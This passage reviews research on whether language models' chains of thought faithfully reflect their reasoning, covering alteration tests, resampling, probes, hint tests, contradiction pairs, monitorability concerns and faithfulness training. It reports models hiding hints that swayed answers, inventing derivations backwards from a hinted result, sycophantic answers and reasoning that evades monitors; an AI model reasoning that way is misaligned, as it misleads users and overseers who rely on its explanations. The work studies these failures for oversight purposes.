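The large gains were mostly on irony and sarcasm. Kimi-K2's score on sarcasm rose from 56.4 to 68.9 with a long chain of thought, and the small model Qwen3-8B went from 32.0 to 67.7 with a tree. But the task has only two labels, so Qwen's direct answers, at 32% correct, were worse than random guessing. Qwen was probably giving one label far too often, and writing a tree may mainly have corrected that. Another small model, Llama 3.1, dropped from 62.1 to 52.2 on the same task when it wrote a chain of thought.

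The modest gains on classification are consistent with an analysis of 20 benchmarks by Sprague and colleagues, which Pan and colleagues describe. In that analysis, chains of thought helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic. On other tasks, they helped much less or lowered performance.

Bagging of cues uses fragments that don't have to form a connected argument. The table compares it with a direct answer and an ordinary chain of thought for the five large models.

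| Model | Question types, direct | Question types, chain of thought | Question types, cues | Sarcasm, direct | Sarcasm, chain of thought | Sarcasm, cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 86.9 | 87.8 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.6 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8 | 86.1 | 87.8 | 67.0 | 64.9 | 59.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 90.2 | 56.4 | 57.2 | 65.0 |
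| Qwen3-Max | 88.4 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 61.9 | 62.5 | 61.6 |

On question types, cues were the best of the seven strategies for every large model except GPT-5.2, although DeepSeek's lead over voting was only 0.01 points. All four small models did worse with cues than with a direct answer. The task may suit cues because a single phrase such as "how many" often determines the question's type. Sarcasm usually depends on how a phrase relates to its context, and on that task cues helped two large models and harmed three.

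These cues also differ from a list such as "refund, delay, polite" because each fragment has its own label. A clerk who saw three votes for "complaint" and two for "praise" would know the decision was close. But, as with the scores in a concept bottleneck, the vote doesn't explain where each label came from.

A small gain shows that a model can do nearly as well without writing, but the model may still use what it writes. Gains and losses can cancel out, as in the 2020 removal test, or the text may lead the model to an answer it would have given anyway. A large gain doesn't show which part of the text helped, so a tester has to change the text to find out.

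### Ways to alter the text

The removal test of 2020 is the simplest such change. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried several others on a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of thought averaged four sentences. For the kettle, the altered texts might be:

    original:     This is the customer's third kettle. It leaks like the
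                  others. "Wonderful" is sarcastic.
    removed:      (no text)
    cut short:    This is the customer's third kettle.
    mistake:      This is the customer's third kettle. It works perfectly.
                  (the model continues from here)
    paraphrase:   The customer has now bought three kettles from the shop.
                  (the model continues from here)
    filler:       ... ... ... ... ... ... ... ...

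**Removal** shows whether the model would have given the same answer without the intermediate text. But as in the opening example, a different text might have changed the answer even if removing the text doesn't.

**Cutting the text short** shows in more detail how much the answer depends on it. Lanham and colleagues cut each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three probably made no difference. The text changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. But the test covers only the sentences the model wrote, and the last three might have changed the answer if they had supported a different one.

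Inserting a mistake into the intermediate text is another way to test whether the answer depends on it. A second model rewrites one sentence to contain an error, and the first model continues from there. In one problem, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the altered text gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6% and chose 4.67%, a wrong option close to that figure, so it was clearly using the text. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Some of the inserted sentences may also not have been real mistakes, since the researchers judged only that at least 80% were plausible mistakes.

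**Paraphrasing** the text checks for private codes, like the one in which "giraffe" meant a complaint, because rewording would probably destroy them. Accuracy stayed about the same after paraphrasing, so the text's usefulness doesn't seem to depend on its exact wording. A code could still survive in something that rewording preserves, such as the order of the text's points.

**Meaningless filler** can test whether the content of the text matters or only its length. A model does some computation for every token, so a longer text gives it more computation before the answer, whatever the words are. Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy, so the extra computation alone didn't explain why the text helped. However, the model wasn't trained to use dots, and it might still do unstated work while it writes ordinary sentences.

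The table compares sensitivity to cuts and to mistakes with the effect of the text on accuracy. Sensitivity is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

| Task | Accuracy without text (%) | Accuracy with text (%) | Sensitivity to cutting | Sensitivity to mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
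| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy science questions | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the logic questions, the text influenced the model's answers even though the model didn't need it. Writing the text raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers were more sensitive to it than on any other task except algebra. On the task of continuing a passage, the text also influenced the answers, but it made the model less accurate. For both tasks, the change in accuracy alone would be a misleading measure of how much the answers depended on the text.

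Lanham and colleagues also found that on most tasks, the answers of larger, more capable models depended less on the intermediate text. This is probably because a model that can solve a problem directly has less use for written steps. The finding is from 2023, before the first reasoning models.

These are averages over many questions, but the shop's clerk wants to know about one message. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapts the cutting, paraphrase and filler tests to single answers. For a chain of ten steps, the tester makes ten altered versions. In the filler test, each version replaces everything after a different step with dots. If the answer stays the same when dots replace everything after step three, the remaining steps count as unfaithful. That word is too strong, because steps four to ten may accurately report a check that the model carried out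 and that happened to confirm the answer.

### Separating the two paths

Causal mediation analysis can measure how much of an effect goes through the text and how much goes around it. Suppose the shop suspects that "Order 4417" affects the label. Let x be the original message and z the text that the model writes for it. Let x′ be the message without the order number and z′ the text that the model writes for that. The tester then mixes messages and texts:

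    effect through the text  =  p(complaint | x, z) − p(complaint | x, z′)
    effect around the text   =  p(complaint | x, z) − p(complaint | x′, z)

If the three probabilities are 0.95 with x and z, 0.90 with x and z′, and 0.55 with x′ and z, the effect through the text is 0.05 and the effect that bypasses it is 0.40. The order number's effect then bypasses the text almost entirely, and the clerk would be wrong to take the sentence about sarcasm as the main reason for the label. If the two effects were reversed, the text would be influential, but the order number would have helped produce the text.

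*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study by Paul and colleagues that used causal mediation to test whether the steps of a chain of thought influence the answer. The method requires pairing a message with a text that the model would not normally produce for it. For instance, a text that quotes the order number makes little sense beside a message without one. The result also applies only to the change tested. If the order number has little effect on the answer except through the text, that doesn't rule out a large direct effect from something else in the message.

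Another approach changes the model instead of the text. According to Wang and colleagues, Tutek and colleagues made a model unlearn the knowledge behind a written step and then checked whether its answer changed. If the step was "Kettles shouldn't leak", the tester would adjust the model's parameters to remove this knowledge, then have the model label the message again. A changed label would suggest that the model had relied on the fact, although unlearning one fact can damage others. The model might also have relied on the fact directly, without reading it in the text, so the test is better evidence that a step describes the model's reasons than that the written words affected the answer.

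Wang and colleagues themselves intervened on concepts inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept. The procedure has four steps:

1. Have the model answer a question directly, and record the active features at the point where it gives the answer.
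2. Have it answer the same question after its chain of thought, and record the features again.
3. Find the features that were active both times.
4. Subtract those shared features from the direct run and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

The experiment used five models of up to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Subtracting the shared features lowered the probability of the answer nearly as much as subtracting an equal number of the strongest features. Subtracting random other features had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The text also didn't always mention the concepts that mattered.

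Wang and colleagues treat a large drop as a sign of a faithful chain of thought, but a model that ignored its text completely would also show one. Its internal activity would be much the same with and without the text, so nearly all the features would be shared and subtracting them would cause a large drop. A large drop may therefore show that both runs used the same concepts, but it doesn't show that the model used what it wrote.

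### Letting the model continue its own text

Nearly all of these tests give the model input of a kind it has rarely encountered, such as an argument that breaks off after one sentence or a row of dots in place of the reasoning. If its answer changes, the unfamiliar input may be the cause, as with the row of zeros in the 2020 removal test. Lanham and colleagues suspected this when dots slightly lowered accuracy on two of their tasks.

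Resampling avoids the problem because the model writes every version itself. The tester keeps the text up to some point, discards the rest, and has the model continue from there many times. The continuations differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. If 50 continuations from just before a sentence mostly end in "praise", and 50 from just after it mostly end in "complaint", the sentence made the model more likely to answer "complaint".

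Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, turned this into a measure of how much each step matters. They took the term "advantage" from reinforcement learning:

    V  =  chance of reaching the same final answer, from just before the step
    Q  =  chance of reaching the same final answer, from just after the step

    advantage  =  Q − V

"The same final answer" means the answer in the model's original response, whether or not it was right. The advantage is positive if the step moved the model towards that answer and negative if it moved the model away. An earlier measure by Bogdan and colleagues, which Du and colleagues discuss, compares the whole distribution of answers before and after a step, so it registers any shift, including one between two answers when neither is the final one.

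The main example comes from a long response to a competition geometry problem. At one point the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, but the chance of reaching its final answer didn't change. Later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. This time it found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

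Du and colleagues say that the two self-checks look equally important from the text alone. This slightly underestimates readers, who might well guess that the one naming a specific point matters more. But such guesses are unreliable in a response with hundreds of steps, most of which make no difference.

They tested this systematically on mathematics problems with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each step they generated 50 continuations, and they counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had shifted the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model's ordinary responses, only about 2% of steps were consequential. Responses to easy problems often had none, while responses to the hardest problems nearly always had at least one. In wrong responses, the step that gave the final answer was the most likely to be consequential,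 which suggests that the model often produced the wrong answer at the end instead of deriving it from earlier steps.

A prompt can also make the written steps redundant. When Du and colleagues added a suggested answer to questions about moral disputes, the share of responses with any consequential step fell from 58% to 15%.

Du and colleagues tested whether language models can pick out the important steps by reading. On problems from the same sources as the training data, the best model without special training reached only about a ninth of the highest attainable score. They then trained other models, which they call critics, for this task and looked at the 0.5% of steps that each critic rated most important. In wrong responses, 55% to 60% of these steps were consequential, close to the best result that the noise in the measurements allowed. In correct responses, only 8% to 16% were. Wrong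 responses may be easier partly because the critic can simply point to the final answer. The poor result for correct responses is more relevant to the clerk, who mostly sees correct labels.

The study tested small models on mathematics, and most of the results come from responses with Qwen's "thinking mode" off. The judges were also language models, so the study doesn't show how well people would do as judges.

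A step with no advantage may still be essential. Suppose a model evaluating "(true and false) or false" writes that "true and false" is false, and then that the whole expression is false. If it always gets the first step right, that step has an advantage of zero, because the chance of the right answer was already 100%. But if it had written "true" there, the final answer would probably have been wrong. Du and colleagues accept this and argue that advantage instead measures whether the step added anything to what one could already predict. To learn whether the answer relies on a step, a tester should therefore also insert a mistake there.

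The same point affects one of Du and colleagues' broader conclusions. With thinking mode on, the share of the smallest model's responses that were likely to be correct from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that thinking mode helps mainly because the model has effectively solved more of the problems before the response begins. But their measure lets the model finish its reasoning each time, so the rise shows only that success became more predictable. A pupil who is reliable at long division is likely to get the right answer from the first line onwards, but still needs to write out the working. Testing whether the model already had the answer would require making it answer without writing the rest of its reasoning.

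### Answers that settle before the text ends

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did exactly that, with much larger models. Resampling was not a practical option for them. A response with 300 steps would need 15,000 continuations at Du's rate, and they point out that the cost can be prohibitive for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has 120 billion, and used three cheaper methods to estimate the final answer from an unfinished chain of thought:

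- A probe, which is a small classifier that they trained on the model's internal activity, predicted the final answer.
- They cut the text off and made the model answer at once.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer the reasoning had settled on, if any.

The probe and the forced answer measure what the model could already have answered, and Gemini's report measures what a reader could tell from the text. On MMLU-Redux, exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, while Gemini could identify the answer only much later. The models kept writing as though they were still working out the answer, which Boppana and colleagues call "performative" reasoning.

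On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together as the text went on. The researchers summarized the difference between the probe and Gemini with a value based on how fast each improved. A value near zero means they improved at the same rate.

| Model | Exam questions | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
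| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is striking for R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS. Even on the hard questions, GPT-OSS seems to have had information about its answer that had not yet appeared in the text.

Model size also mattered. Boppana and colleagues repeated the exam questions with smaller models trained on R1's output. The probe could generally predict a larger model's answer earlier in the text, although the three models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the text. The same question can therefore require written reasoning in one model but not in another, which agrees with what Lanham and colleagues found in 2023.

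"Performative" may be a harsh word for some of this text. A person who is fairly sure of an answer may still go through the alternatives, and an honest record of that would look undecided until the end. Gemini could also say that the text didn't yet settle the matter, which would delay its reports. And a probe can detect information that the model has but isn't yet acting on. The forced answers are stronger evidence because the model itself gave them, though after a text that broke off early.

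Stopping the reasoning early tested whether the remaining text was necessary. When Boppana and colleagues ended the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident, they saved up to 80% of the tokens on the exam questions and 30% on the graduate-level ones, with similar accuracy. Most of the text on the exam questions was therefore unnecessary for accuracy, but it was not necessarily meaningless. Passages in which the model backtracked or expressed a sudden realization appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe showed a large change in the expected answer, so they were a fair sign that the model had been uncertain somewhere in that response. The evidence was inconsistent on whether the change happened at the same point in the text.

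### Computation that leaves no text

A change in a model's design can also make its text less necessary. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can get only so far in a single step of computation, so for a hard problem it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in. Recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, relaxes this limit by running the model's internal state through some of its layers several times, so the model can do more work between one written word and the next. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* linked such a technique to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of the model. OpenAI's chief scientist,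 Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that they had limited its use so that the reasoning would stay legible.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much recurrent depth contributed to Astra's lower monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, but it doesn't mention recurrent depth. Pachocki told critics that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), partly supports him. It found that some architectural changes improve a model's reasoning without a chain of thought, but so does getting better at predicting text, the basic aim of initial training. A model with a conventional design can therefore come to rely less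 on its chain of thought just by improving. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) calls for all the leading developers to publish data on this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

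## Influences that the text leaves out

Intermediate text can affect an answer and still omit what decided it. For example, if "Order 4417" in the input led the model to write a sentence about the customer's sarcasm, editing that sentence would not reveal the order number's influence. To find such an influence, a tester has to alter the input and check whether the text mentions the change.

### How a hint test works

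The usual method is the hint test, which is easiest to run on multiple-choice questions. The tester adds a cue that points to a particular answer and looks at what the model writes. In an invented example:

    Which of these metals melts at the lowest temperature?
    (A) tin    (B) lead    (C) zinc    (D) aluminium

    without hint:  Tin melts at 232 °C, well below the others.      → A

    hint:          A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.

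    with hint:     Lead is soft and melts over an ordinary fire,
                   so its melting point must be the lowest.         → B

The test has four steps:

1. Ask the question without the hint and record the answer.
2. Add a hint that points to a different answer, and ask again.
3. Keep the question only if the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the new text mentions the hint.

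The result is a rate:

    mention rate = (changed answers whose text mentions the hint)
                   / (all answers that the hint changed)

If hints change 60 out of 200 answers and 15 of those 60 texts mention the hint, the rate is 25%. The other 140 questions don't count because the hint had no influence on the answer that the text could mention.

The test is appealing because the tester knows one cause of the answer in advance. The tester can't be certain of that cause, though, since a model that is unsure between tin and lead might have switched for some other reason. The test also covers only the influences that someone thought to plant, so a shop that never suspected order numbers wouldn't test for them.

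### From two models to twelve

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this kind of test in 2023. In one version, the correct option in a prompt was always in the same position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern, even when it led to wrong answers, and wrote detailed arguments for those answers without ever mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

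In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The texts that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity.

Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8 and the result to 4. Tracing the internal computation showed that the model had worked backwards from the 4 and written 0.8 because 4/5 is 0.8.

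Young then ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The hints included a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had given a certain answer before, a tag containing the supposed answer, and a stolen answer key. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Young used two methods to judge whether the text acknowledged the hint. In the first, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, any text with a telltale phrase, such as "professor said", counted as acknowledging the hint, and a panel of three models judged the rest.

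| Model | Phrases, then panel (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 82.6 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |

The methods' results differed most for the professor's opinion. Among the texts that followed that opinion, the phrase method found an acknowledgement in 97.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 53.9%. A model can write that a professor favours B and that it will check, then argue for B as though the check had settled the matter. The rate changes by more than 40 percentage points depending on whether the definition of acknowledgement includes such texts.

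R1's rate varies so much between studies that a single figure means little. R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study, 74.8% in Young's, and 59% in Chua and Evans's, where DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 7%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader criterion and possible updates to R1 explain the gap between 39% and 74.8%, so the higher figure isn't evidence of progress.

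Comparisons within one study are safer. In Young's study, model size hardly predicted the rate of acknowledgement. The rate was 56.3% for QwQ-32B and 81.0% for another model with 32 billion parameters. The kind of hint mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 79.4% of the texts that followed the stolen answer key as acknowledging the hint, but only 35.5% of those that followed the model's supposed earlier answer.

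These rates describe the chain of thought, which users may never see. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a model had followed the hint, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In 11.8% they appeared in neither. GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers. The search was crude, and words like "source" and "consistent" also appear in ordinary reasoning. Even so, a clerk who sees only the final answer, or a summary like the one OpenAI showed for o1, would probably miss most of the acknowledgements.

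### Asking the model about the hint

A simpler approach is to ask the model whether anything influenced it. Mehta (2026) tried this in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, a study of 9,154 trials with 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under an ordinary instruction to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints and whether these had influenced them, they said they had noticed hints in 99.4% of trials.

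The 20.7% isn't comparable with the rates above because it covers every trial with a hint, including the many in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly. In those trials, leaving the hint out of the text may be harmless.

Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. The follow-up question is weak evidence for this, because a model could look back at the original question and find the hint there. Mehta also concedes that asking about hints may itself prompt a yes. In 382 trials of the main experiment, a model followed the hint without mentioning it. Mehta classes 317 of these as denials in the follow-up and only 65 as admissions, yet nearly every model admitted noticing the hint. These figures are consistent only if most of the 317 denials were about the hint's influence. For the shop, asking the model would therefore confirm that the message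 contains an order number, which the clerk can already see, but not that the number affected the label.

Telling the models that their reasoning was being observed made no significant difference (21.8%). When told to look for hints and report them, the models mentioned the hint every time in the main experiment, and 85% to 90% of the time in a later one with more kinds of hint. But Mehta also gave this instruction with questions that contained no hint, and the models still reported one in 68.2% of 220 trials.

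That last figure may be too high. Mehta counted reports with an automatic search for words such as "hint" and "metadata" and didn't check the results by hand, so a model that wrote "I see no hints here" could have been counted as reporting one. With the instruction, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the share of answers that followed the misleading hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. The questions weren't matched between conditions, which may account for part of the change.

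### Contradictions that need no hint

The shop's messages don't contain planted hints such as a professor's opinion. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for omitted influences in ordinary questions. They asked each question in both directions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", so that the correct answer to one was yes and to the other no. They put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models and collected ten responses to every question.

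Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, correctly answered no, on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. Someone who saw only one of these arguments might find it convincing. Across 200 responses to each question, the model answered no 99% of the time to the first and 63% of the time to the second.

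Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that type of question leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 points.
- It did worse on the question where this leaning pointed to the wrong answer.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
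| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04 |

The rates are much lower than in hint tests, partly because the conditions are strict and partly because the questions were not chosen to mislead the models. The lowest rates need careful interpretation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking had two unfaithful pairs, but it also failed to commit to an answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With a larger thinking budget, that share fell to 6.5% and the rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly, because the model made up reasons for answers it had previously declined to give. The researchers also estimate that about 2% of their pairs remain ambiguous after filtering, which is higher than the best models' rates of unfaithful pairs.

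A contradiction doesn't prove that the text is unfaithful. Changing the order of a question may lead a model to recall different facts. If it then bases its answer on them, its text gives the real cause of the answer even when the facts are wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. In the typical model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs differed only in the facts cited, which recall might explain. Recall can't explain the 18% in which only the argument changed, as with the river and the salt flat. They also found signs of the leaning in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began, though they call this evidence preliminary.

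The same paper reports a different kind of omission in competition mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked to find every whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tried one example for n = 2, which failed, then referred to a "careful examination" and concluded that only n = 1 works. The answer is right, but no examination appears in the text, and in a separate conversation the same model judged the step invalid. The answer must have come from something other than the written argument. For all three developers in this part of the study, the reasoning model took such shortcuts less often than the same developer's ordinary model.

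The shop can use the reversal method even if it doesn't know which influence to look for. It could ask "Is this message a complaint or praise?" and then "Is this message praise or a complaint?" If the label changes with the order of the options, the clerk shouldn't take either sentence about the customer as the full reason for the label.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

Researchers largely agree on these results and disagree about what they imply. Barez and colleagues, who first released their paper in 2025 and revised it in November 2026, argue that a chain of thought by itself is not an adequate explanation. They set four requirements for a faithful one:

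- **Causal relevance.** Each step has to matter. If the model still answers "complaint" after someone changes "the kettle leaks" to "the kettle doesn't leak", the step is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer has to depend on the written reasoning and not on something else, such as the order number.
- **Completeness.** The text has to disclose every critical cause, though not every computation.
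- **Soundness.** The reasoning should meet the standards of its field, such as logic or law.

They call the four jointly necessary, but also write that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly. The second statement is easier to defend, since a text can accurately report bad reasoning.

Barez and colleagues worry that people rely on chains of thought without checking them. They collected 1,000 papers on the subject from April 2024 to June 2025 and had GPT-4o classify excerpts. In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim about a method or about safety would fail if the chain of thought didn't reflect the model's computation. The share was 14 of 35 papers in medicine and 14 of 37 in autonomous robots and vehicles. These figures measure how much researchers depend on the assumption, not how often it was false in their systems. Barez and colleagues still support using chains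 of thought for communication and for monitoring, since a monitor can benefit even if only some of a model's bad intentions appear in the text. When the text is used as an explanation, they want independent tests reported alongside it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread over many components working in parallel, so a short text that compresses it can be expected to leave things out, though what it includes may still be accurate. They add that the tests can also make the opposite error, by passing a text that mentions a hint that did not affect the decision.

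Their own hint tests on three small models gave the usual poor result, with at least 80% of the texts leaving out the hint that had changed the answer. They then ran other tests on the texts that left out the hint. For one model, replacing the text with dots changed the answer in up to 60% of cases. Making that model unlearn individual steps changed its answer for at least half of the texts on which they could run the test.

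They also used causal mediation to separate the hint's direct effect from its effect through the text. They gave the model the question without the hint, along with a text it had written under the hint's influence that didn't mention the hint. This made the hinted answer more likely. In the example about metals, the remark that lead melts over an ordinary fire could push a model towards B even if it had never seen the professor's opinion. The text therefore carries part of the hint's effect and doesn't only justify a decision already made.

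### What faithful@k measures

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument rests on sampling. If a model omits the hint only because it has to be selective, they reason, it should mention the hint in some of its texts if it writes enough of them. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of k texts mentions the hint. For each question, let n be the number of sampled texts that end in the hinted answer and c the number of those that mention the hint:

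    faithful@k = average over questions of  [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all k texts omit the hint. If 2 of 10 texts mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.20 and faithful@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

With a hint from a Stanford professor, one of the small models, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, came close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. The claim that a larger budget raises mention of the hint to as much as 90% comes from the Gemma result. A larger budget here means more texts, not longer ones. For hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, more texts made little difference to any of the three small models. Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved with all three kinds of hint.

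The steady rise doesn't support Zaman and Srivastava's conclusion that the texts are incomplete, rather than the model being only occasionally faithful. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its texts would also reach about 0.9 at k = 16, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89. A model that almost never mentioned it would stay near zero, as happened with the metadata and the black squares. The measure shows that Gemma can mention the professor, but not that the texts without the professor are accurate summaries. The clerk also normally sees one text, not sixteen.

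Another weakness is the judge that looked for mentions of the hint, since only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real and it caught only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their dot and unlearning tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. But false detections matter more for faithful@k, where one among 16 texts is enough to count as a success.

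The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that hints often change answers without appearing in the text, and both want other tests used alongside it. Neither expects a text to report every computation, and neither claims that chains of thought are all faithful or all useless. Barez and colleagues also distinguish texts that merely omit information from texts that describe a false decision process.

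Barez and colleagues disagree with Zaman and Srivastava about what an explanation has to include. Barez and colleagues consider a hint that flips the answer a critical cause, so a text that omits it is unfaithful even if everything the text does mention played a part. Zaman and Srivastava define faithfulness as whether the stated reasoning matches the computation behind the decision, and they treat completeness separately. Barez and colleagues reply in one sentence that hint tests can overstate the problem but that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous, which doesn't resolve the disagreement about definitions.

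For the shop, the choice depends on what the clerk needs to know. The tests that Zaman and Srivastava favour are suitable for checking whether the leak and the sarcasm had any effect on the label, but not whether the customer would have received the same label with a different order number. For that, the clerk needs to know the omitted cause, whatever the omission is called.

### Training a model to mention what influenced it

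If models can mention an influence but usually don't, training might change the habit. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a text if it lets a reader predict how the model would answer a different version of the question. Their method has five steps:

1. Make two versions of a question, for instance one with a cue such as the user's opinion and one without.
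2. Have the model answer both, with a chain of thought.
3. Show another model, the simulator, the text and answer for the first version, and have it predict the answer to the second. If the prediction is right, the text counts as faithful.
4. Have the model rewrite its unfaithful texts, up to ten times each, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model to make the faithful texts more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

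Steps 2 to 5 then repeat for several rounds. The method rewards the model for reporting that a cue changed the answer when it did, and for not citing the cue when it made no difference. It doesn't discourage the model from following cues.

In one example, a woman ate a donut that her husband had been saving. She asks whether this was morally unacceptable and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B called the matter minor and answered no. After training, it first argued that eating the donut was unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. The answer is as sycophantic as before, but a reader can now tell that the model would have answered yes if she hadn't given her opinion.

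Hase and Potts measured success with a score that combines recall, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected, with the rate of false alarms:

    score = √( recall × (1 − false-alarm rate) )

The score for GPT-OSS-120B rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. Prompting was much less effective, even when the prompt described the test. The table gives some results for that model and a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

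| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on inference between sentences, GPT-OSS | 12 | 87 |
| Score for cues that favour an answer, Qwen3 | 34 | 72 |
| Score for cues that count against an answer, Qwen3 | 53 | 57 |

The false-alarm rate in the first row stayed below 3%, so the model hadn't just learned to report a cue's influence every time. It also improved on kinds of cue that weren't in its training. But the last row shows a serious failure, because a cue that marked an option as incorrect still changed answers and the model barely improved at reporting it.

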